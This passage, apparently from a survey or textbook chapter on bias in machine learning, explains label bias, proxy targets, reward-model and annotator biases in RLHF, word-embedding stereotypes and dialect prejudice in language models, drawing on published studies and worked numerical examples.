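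Petersen and colleagues call random labeling errors "label noise" and reserve "label bias" for errors that are not completely random within a group. Noise means a model needs more examples to learn from, and it can make comparisons between groups misleading. Petersen and colleagues cite a finding that standard chest X-ray collections have the noisiest labels for the oldest patients, so a model's measured accuracy for those patients may be lower than its real accuracy. The formula from Shah and colleagues cannot distinguish the two cases, because annotators recorded 19% of group B's posts as hateful in both. Distinguishing them requires checking which posts the annotators got wrong.

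Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one reader likes and another finds too long. In such cases there is no true label to recover, so P(Y|A) has to be chosen. A three-to-two split among annotators may come from carelessness, a dialect that two of them understand, or a real difference in taste, and the split alone is not enough to identify the cause.

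### Hate-speech labels and African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for label bias in two collections of tweets widely used to train hate-speech detectors. Paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as "hate speech", "offensive" or "none", and about 100,000 in the other as "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates from a tweet's vocabulary how likely it is to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. The correlations with "hate speech" (−0.06) and "hateful" (0.14) were much weaker, so the problem mostly concerns language that annotators found rude.

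They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it gave one of these labels to tweets that the annotators had not labelled that way.

| Training collection | Wrongly predicted label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Annotators had labeled these tweets as not offensive, so these errors are in addition to any mistakes in the labels. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Its accuracy on African American English is consistent with the error rate above only if annotators had called at least 87% of those tweets offensive, in which case a classifier that flags almost everything will score well. On new tweets from users who had reported their race,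 this classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users.

None of this proves that the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. The smaller collection also came from a search for terms in a hate-speech database. Black speakers use some disparaging terms among themselves without offence, so the search may have contributed to the correlation.

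A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and collected five new judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions, using different workers for each condition. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" when asked whether a tweet in African American English was offensive.

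| Information given to workers | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in every condition, so the fall in the middle column must come from what the workers knew or how they felt about it. The fall from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant. Part of the original labelling therefore depended on missing context, but the experiment does not show which judgements were correct. About three-quarters of the workers identified as white, and some may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced. Excusing an abusive tweet because of its author's race is also a labelling error.

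Later work suggests that missing context is not the whole explanation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Telling such annotators about the dialect may not change their labels much. The paper also describes how Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five sets of annotated tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse more often in African American English, so the pattern is not limited to one team of annotators.

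### Health costs in place of health needs

Label bias can also arise when every label is accurate. US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical and insurance records. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

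The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and race was not among its features. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

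To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in the simulation, but no retrained model achieved that share. To test the effect of the target, they also trained three models on the same features and in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in roughly the top 3%.

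| Label | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group. The models differed much less in how well they identified expensive or ill patients, so an evaluation based on overall accuracy would have revealed little of this disparity. Doctors didn't make up the difference either, since 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores.

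The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The programme exists partly to save money, but even a health system whose only aim was to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies and can even raise spending on primary care. Using avoidable costs as the label also selects more Black patients.

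### When extra information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every available feature, assuming it can ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that the extra features can make predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Their main example is a model that courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime, but that developers can train only on arrests.

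Suppose police make an arrest for one in ten offences in a lightly policed neighbourhood and one in five in a heavily policed one. Ana lives in the lightly policed neighbourhood and Ben in the heavily policed one, and each has two past arrests.

1. Two arrests imply about 20 past offences for Ana and about 10 for Ben, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police.
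2. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour, but imperfectly. If the average is 10 offences in both neighbourhoods and people tend to move halfway towards it, Ana will commit about 15 offences over the next period and Ben about 10.
3. At the local arrest rates, Ana can expect 1.5 arrests and Ben 2.
4. A model that knows the neighbourhood and predicts arrests will therefore rate Ben as the higher risk, although Ana will commit more crimes. A model that knows only their past arrests will give them the same score, which is closer to the truth.

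The general result concerns squared error on the true outcome, for models that predict the average proxy label for people with the same features. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the extra one. Then

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C

V is the average variance that Z adds to the predictions for people with the same X. C is the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among people with the same X. When the labels are true, C equals V, so the difference is −V and an extra feature can never make predictions worse. With a proxy label, C may be smaller than V, and Z makes predictions worse whenever C is less than half of V. This includes every case in which Z moves the predictions in the wrong direction, as the neighbourhood did for Ana and Ben. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra features still help.

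V can be calculated from data, but C depends on the true outcome, which the developer doesn't have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They compared a model based on age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed area. Since nobody had recorded who actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the larger model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to.

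Their health example doesn't need this assumption about the outcome because Obermeyer and colleagues had released data on both costs and illness (with synthetic values, to protect patients). One model predicted costs from 150 features. The other excluded past spending and demographic data, and predicted costs from only the 128 features that described current health. Although both models predicted costs, the second was better at identifying patients' health needs. At every programme size, it selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

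### Human preferences as labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to adjust a language model after its initial training, has introduced a new kind of label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a process in which annotators rank a model's answers and developers use the combined rankings to train a reward model that scores answers. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If annotators systematically undervalue answers in one dialect, the reward model can learn to do the same and pass the error on to the language model.

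Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers into the probability that a person prefers answer 1:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose group A supplies 75% of the annotators and group B the rest. Nine in ten members of group A prefer answer 1, and nine in ten members of group B prefer answer 2. Then 70% of the labels favour answer 1, so the fitted score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in its favour. Fitting each group separately would give a difference of about 2.2 in favour of the answer that group prefers. Although every annotator reported an honest preference, the pooled scores rank the answers in the opposite order to the one most of group B prefers. Adding members of group B until the two groups were equal in size would reduce the difference to zero, and the scores would then reflect neither group's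 preference.

Mixed preferences can also corrupt what a reward model learns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text.

Some labels may not express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often make up an answer on the spot or interpret the same question differently, as survey researchers have observed for decades. In data from two RLHF collections, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency skewed in one direction, so it would not average out like random noise. But if people from one background find the questions harder to interpret, removing inconsistent annotators will also make the pool less representative.

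In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. Every reward model picked the preferred answer less often after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

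All 17 models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than its African American English translation. That may partly reflect the quality of the translations, since linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated the output of part of the translation method as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts translated by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they are also an imperfect test.

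Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models and suggest that this explains part of the drop in accuracy. That part would be selection bias, so the drop does not show that annotators were prejudiced. Isolating label bias would require training reward models on the same texts with labels from different annotators.

Reward models from different developers seem to share some leanings. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put 493 questions from US opinion surveys to seven reward models and compared the answers they scored highly with those of 60 demographic groups. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people in general, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal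 education. Prompts that asked the reward models to favour a particular group's views did not correct the pattern. Because Elle compared the models with survey respondents, the study cannot show whether the pattern came from annotators' preferences or from the language models underlying the reward models.

### Language models as annotators

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models to label data. The labels then come from a few systems that may all make the same mistakes, instead of from a pool of people who disagree with one another. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models labelled 35 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair had the same content, but one was in standard American English and the other in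 African American English.

| Question about the text or its writer | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models showing a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The models' results on toxicity are much harder to defend than their results on professionalism, because the two texts in a pair said the same thing. For professionalism, one could argue that most employers take "professional" to mean "close to standard English", so the results reflected a convention. A later section covers dialect prejudice in language models more generally.

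Names had much smaller effects. In a separate test with 211 short biographies, replacing a typically white name with a typically Black one raised the share of "aggressive" labels by about one point. The share rose for 18 of the 19 models, but the increase was statistically significant for only one. For hiring, the effect favored Black names by 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against discrimination by name, which auditors can easily check for, and have mostly overlooked dialect. If so, a model that labels dialect speakers very differently would still pass an audit based only on names.

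Researchers usually check a model's labels against human ones on a small sample, but Törnberg doubts that this will reveal the problem. Suppose a researcher checks 200 texts, 20 of them in African American English. A 9-point difference in toxicity adds only about two wrong labels, which could easily pass for chance. If the human annotators misread the dialect too, the comparison will show no error. Taking a majority vote among several models would not help either, since nearly all err in the same direction.

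### Weighting annotators and using their disagreement

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Annotation models instead estimate how reliable each annotator is. A typical model starts from the majority labels, measures how often each annotator agrees with them, recomputes the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats until the results settle. For a yes-or-no label whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). An annotator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one careful annotator can outvote seven careless ones.

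Shah and colleagues consider such estimates much less biased than majority votes, which is true when annotators make their mistakes independently. But the method can make the bias worse when most annotators share a misreading. If four annotators in five take group B's greeting for an insult, the fifth disagrees with the majority on every such post, and the model scores her as unreliable. To avoid this, the model needs outside information, such as posts that speakers of the dialect have already labelled.

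Another approach uses disagreement between annotators in training. Shah and colleagues describe a 2014 method by Barbara Plank and others that reduces the influence of doubtful labels by adjusting the model less on examples that annotators often confuse. A related method trains on the proportion of annotators who chose a label, so a post flagged by three out of five has a target of 0.6 instead of "offensive". Both methods keep information about disagreement that a majority vote discards, but neither detects an error that every annotator makes. If all five misread the greeting, the post counts as a clear case. And if dialect posts cause most of the disagreement, the model learns less about the people who write them when disputed examples get less weight. Proportions also depend on who the annotators are, and a moderator must still decide whether to remove the post.

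Developers can address that dependence by changing the pool of annotators, or by reweighting it as survey researchers do with respondents. This works best when they keep each group's judgements separate, because a minority that is correctly represented can still be outvoted on every post. Someone must then decide whose judgement should count for which posts.

### Choosing a better target

When the label is a poor proxy, better annotation will not help, and the direct remedy is to predict a different target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for hospitals, uses "label bias" only for this problem and has developers ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from their own case that "label biases are fixable". They achieved the 84% reduction by changing the label, without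 a new training method, which supports their conclusion at least for that tool.

The data had to include a count of active chronic conditions, and that count had its own flaws. It leaves out conditions that no doctor has diagnosed, so it probably still understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. It is also a proxy, because the programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the sickest.

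If the true outcome is too expensive to record for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample. Even a sample too small to train on can show which features improve predictions of the true outcome and which only improve predictions of the proxy. This is feasible for some outcomes, such as speeding. They cite researchers who estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding. For most other offences, no comparable record exists, so a developer relies on an untested assumption about who commits crimes whether they include the neighbourhood as a feature or leave it out.

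## Textual bias from word use and word associations

A model that uses only people's writing as input can make biased predictions even when its dataset covers the right people and has correct labels. The cause may be a difference in how groups use words or a stereotype stored in the model's representation of language (semantic bias).

### When groups use words differently

Groups often describe the same thing in different words, so the probability of a given text, P(text|Y, A), depends on the writer's group A even when the true outcome Y is the same. Suppose older tenants whose heating has failed tend to write "the boiler has packed up", while younger ones write "heating's dead". Either phrase signals an urgent request whoever writes it, so a model with enough examples can learn both. If the model misses one phrase because the data contain too few requests from the group that uses it, the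 cause is selection bias, and more data will help.

If different groups of writers use the same words to mean different things, P(Y|text, A) varies with A and more data will not help. For example, teenagers use "sick" as praise, while octogenarians use it to express disgust. Suppose each group uses the word in its own sense 90% of the time and writes half of the reviews that contain it. A model that sees only the word can be right at most half the time, while one that also had the writer's age would be right 90% of the time for both groups. Shah and colleagues cite several studies in which information about writers made text classifiers more accurate, and suggest that it could reduce error disparities. However, the developer has to know or guess the writer's age, which the writer may not want to reveal.

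P(Y|text, A) can also differ between groups that use words identically. Suppose "leak" appears in half of all urgent requests and a tenth of all others, in both groups. If half of the first group's requests are urgent but only a fifth of the second's, a request that mentions a leak is urgent 83% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. This difference arises only because the first group has urgent problems more often. To detect a difference in word use, one has to compare how often the groups use a word when the outcome is the same.

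### Depression and Facebook posts

Words can also carry information about one group but very little about another, as Rai and colleagues found with depression. They recruited 868 US Facebook users, half Black and half white. The two groups were similar in age and had the same mix of men and women. All participants had completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on the severity of depression, and agreed to share their status updates.

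Earlier research had found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. In this sample, that was true only of white users. Black users wrote these words more often overall than white users, but no more often when they were more depressed. Their use varied from person to person about as much as white users' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the missing link. Rai and colleagues identified 23 topics expressing negative emotions that were linked to depression in the whole sample. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, the link held only among white users. For the other 18, they found no significant difference by race.

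They then trained models to predict depression scores, using similar amounts of text from each group. Some models used short word sequences, word categories and topics, and others used embeddings from BERT, a language model released in 2018. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

| Features | Trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
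|---|---|---|---|
| Words, categories and topics | white users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, categories and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT embeddings | white users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT embeddings | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. With the first set of features, this share is about 15% for white users when the model was trained on white users, and less than 2% for Black users whichever group it was trained on.

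Training on Black users' own posts did not raise the correlation for Black users, which was 0.126 instead of 0.132, so selection bias is not the whole problem. The model trained on Black users even did somewhat better on white users (0.204), although with 434 people in each group this difference could easily be chance. The gap between 0.392 and 0.126 is far too large to be chance. The features seem to be less predictive of depression for Black users, and a more representative sample would not change this.

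The gap may also arise partly because 434 people is a small sample for learning patterns in language. The model for white users had no more data, so sample size alone cannot explain the gap, but if depression appears in more varied ways among Black users, a model would need more examples to learn them. Black users may also disclose less about their mood on Facebook. Rai and colleagues cite reports that depressed people hold back negative emotions in communities that stigmatise mental illness. They suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language at all, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice and speed of speech. The questionnaire could also be less accurate for one group, which would be a problem with the labels. The study cannot separate these possibilities because all the posts came from one platform.

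There is a lot of research on such models. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024. Most tried to detect depressive disorders from social media posts, mainly with models derived from BERT. Of the 201 studies, 107 discussed problems of bias or clinical usefulness in data collection, but only 45 discussed them in the definition of the outcome. Adding Black users' posts achieved nothing, at least at this scale, so treating the bias in the table above as a shortage of data and recruiting more Black users may not reduce it.

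### How word embeddings store stereotypes

Semantic bias concerns how texts describe groups, regardless of who wrote them. Researchers first measured it in word embeddings, which were standard in language software in the 2010s. These give each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that tend to appear near similar words get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

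*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Differences between these vectors can represent relationships. For example, "man" minus "woman" was close to "king" minus "queen", but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". When the researchers ranked occupations along the direction from "she" to "he", the "she" end included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the "he" end included philosopher, captain and architect. US crowd workers agreed that these patterns matched common stereotypes.

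Counting word pairs would have missed some of this. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because people tend to leave out what they take for granted, so a simple count would associate "nurse" with "male". The embedding placed "nurse" closer to "female" because a word's vector depends on all the words that appear around it.

Analogies alone are weak evidence. Shah and colleagues note that Malvina Nissim and others have questioned how informative analogies are. The usual search excludes the words in the question from the possible answers, so it cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", even if that is the closest match.

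### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced a more systematic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". WEAT replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

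The test needs two lists of target words, such as technical and caring occupations, and two lists of attribute words, such as male and female terms. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w) = average cosine of w with the male terms − average cosine of w with the female terms

The effect size is then

d = (average s in the first target list − average s in the second) / standard deviation of s across all target words

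Here is an invented example with two words in each target list.

| Target word | Average cosine with male terms | Average cosine with female terms | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| programmer | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| librarian | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

The averages are 0.10 for the first two words and −0.10 for the others, and the standard deviation is about 0.105, so d is 0.20 / 0.105, or 1.91. The maximum is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) state in an earlier draft of the paper. But if every value of s were one tenth as large, d would still be 1.91. A large effect size means that the two lists barely overlap, but it does not measure how strong the associations are.

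The test checks whether such a result could be due to chance by dividing the same target words into two equal lists in every possible way and counting how often the difference is at least as large. With two words in each list, there are only six divisions, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words from the web. They took their word lists from published psychological studies and found every stereotype they looked for.

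| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | career, family | 1.81 |
| Science, arts | male terms, female terms | 1.24 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 |

Some word associations reflect facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in that occupation who were women in 2015. An embedding without this information would represent the world less accurately. Whether the association is a bias depends on the ideal distribution. An economist estimating the make-up of the workforce may want to use the association, but an employer ranking applicants should not.

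WEAT can only find an association that somebody has thought to test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of a US expert who does not think of caste and so overlooks a bias against certain Indian surnames. The paper describes a method that generates the tests automatically from the embedding.

### Removing a direction from the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the stereotypes. Their aim was for words that are neutral by definition, such as "nurse", to be equally close to "he" and "she", while "queen" and "father" kept their gender. If g is a vector of length 1 pointing along the gender direction, the central step replaces each neutral word's vector w with

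w′ = w − (w · g)g

This subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g. The researchers reported that crowd workers found much less gender bias afterwards, and that the embedding still performed well on standard tasks.

Removing the gender direction from an embedding can leave stereotypes in place because they affect other directions too. For example, an embedding might give each word two numbers, the first of which represents gender. "Nurse" is (−0.4, 0.6), "receptionist" is (−0.3, 0.5), "engineer" is (0.3, −0.5) and "programmer" is (0.4, −0.6). Debiasing sets the first number to zero, so all four words are equally close to "he" and "she". But the second number is still positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for the other two, so a program could use it to sort the words into the same two groups as before.

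Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was among the five occupations most closely associated with "softball" rather than "football", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender. After debiasing, "receptionist" dropped out of the top five and "infielder" and "major leaguer" joined it, so the method removed at least some indirect bias. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that much of it remained. Words that had been strongly male or female before debiasing still clustered together afterwards, and a classifier could still predict which gender each word had been associated with.

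### Dialect prejudice in language models

In a modern language model, the vector of numbers that represents a word changes with the word's context, so there is no single vector to test. Researchers instead measure the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Shah and colleagues describe a 2019 study of BERT in which Keita Kurita and others compared the probability of "he" or "she" in a sentence that named an occupation with the probability of the same word when the occupation was hidden.

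Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used probabilities to study attitudes to African American English. They adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise technique, in which listeners judge recordings of speakers of different languages or dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. They inserted each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. Race was never mentioned. For each adjective, they then compared

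log [ P(adjective | African American English text) / P(adjective | standard English text) ]

averaged over all the pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after one version and 0.2% after the other, the result for that pair is log 1.5, or about 0.41. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect, as real people's writing does. The overall results were similar.

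The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the older models, the adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Hofmann and colleagues compared these adjectives with those chosen in a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans described ethnic groups. The models' associations were closest to the 1933 answers and even more negative. The comparison is loose because the human participants picked the adjectives that best fitted a group, while the models' adjectives are ranked by how much more likely the dialect makes them, so even a top-ranked adjective can be improbable.

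When the researchers asked the models about African Americans by name, the answers were much more positive. To test whether training with human feedback had caused this contrast, they compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect speakers. This is a single pair of models, which may also have differed in other ways. Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers.

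The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and treated them more harshly in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The trials show that dialect alone can change a model's choice between two outcomes. They are little help in estimating how often a real system would go wrong, because nobody should be convicted on the basis of an unrelated tweet.

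Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from web text, including parodies of Black speech. Developers filter out much of the openly racist material and use human feedback to discourage models from repeating the rest. But common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

Scarcity may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets are in African American English. Because this share is so small, any parodies in it could strongly influence what a model associates with the dialect.

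### Results from newer models

Later studies have found dialect prejudice in newer models and other languages. The 19 models that Törnberg tested as annotators in early 2026 showed it, as the section on labels described. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects and their standard German translations. Each prompt presented one writer using a dialect and another using standard German. In one task, the model assigned adjectives to them. In the other, it wrote a short profile of each and then made a recommendation, such as which writer should visit a recruitment stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers.

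The researchers scored both tasks from −1 to 1, where 0 is unbiased and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. For decisions related to education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, so about 95% of its decisions assigned the dialect writer the less educated option. Decisions showed significant bias in all but three of 120 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt.

These scores measure how consistently a model leans one way, so even a slight preference can produce a high score if the model has to choose. A system that rated each applicant separately might show a smaller difference. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking three models to rate the tweets from Hofmann and colleagues' paired set on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, either one at a time or in pairs. Even when tweets were rated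 one at a time, those in standard English got better ratings on nearly every trait. The gap was moderate for "articulate" (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, depending on the model) and very small for "determined". Rating both versions side by side increased DeepSeek-V3's average gap by 52% and widened the other two models' gaps for most traits. Further versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. An employer who uses a model to compare applicants may therefore get more biased results than a test of individual ratings would suggest.

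German dialect speakers fared worse in most of the significant comparisons when the prompt said "writes in Bavarian dialect" than when it contained a sample of the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, for two of their models, when they compared tweets side by side. Both teams present this as contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found, but that earlier study named a race rather than a way of speaking. The different results fit Törnberg's suggestion that developers have mostly overlooked dialect.

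Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, give more reason for caution about the size of the effect. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 260 sentences in four varieties: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts asked the model to describe the writer as a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely for African American English, 13% more likely for Nigerian Pidgin and about 15% less likely for Nigerian Standard English. But these differences were only modestly larger than those they got by replacing the sentences with trivial facts, such as whether the person liked red or blue.

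The direction of the effect was more convincing than its size. All ten models associated African American English with more negative adjectives for roommates, and nine did so for neighbours. The results for Nigerian Pidgin are harder to interpret because positive adjectives also became more likely, and for roommates, the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount. This looks more like a general shift in probabilities after unfamiliar text than a stereotype.

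Unfamiliarity with a dialect could also explain some of the prejudice. Abdullah and Orji found that the varieties the models had most difficulty predicting also attracted the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. But they compared only four varieties, and a language model wrote the sentences in both Nigerian varieties, which two native speakers then checked. Other studies tested the explanation by adding errors to standard text. Bui and colleagues altered about half the words at random and found that the models still judged real dialect more harshly than the altered text on every trait except friendliness. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that neither noisy text nor other dialects, such as Appalachian English, could account for their results. Unfamiliarity therefore explains at most part of the prejudice against African American English and German dialects, though it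 may explain most of the prejudice against Nigerian Pidgin.

Attempts to correct the prejudice have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap in ratings between the versions shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Asking the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

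Another approach, activation steering, resembles the debiasing of word vectors. It changes a model's internal activity while the model is running. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models tended to continue text in African American English with standard English. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponded to dialect, and adding it changed this preference more than instructions or extra training did. The study measured which continuation the models preferred, so it does not show that steered models would judge dialect speakers more fairly.

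### Whether associations carry over to decisions

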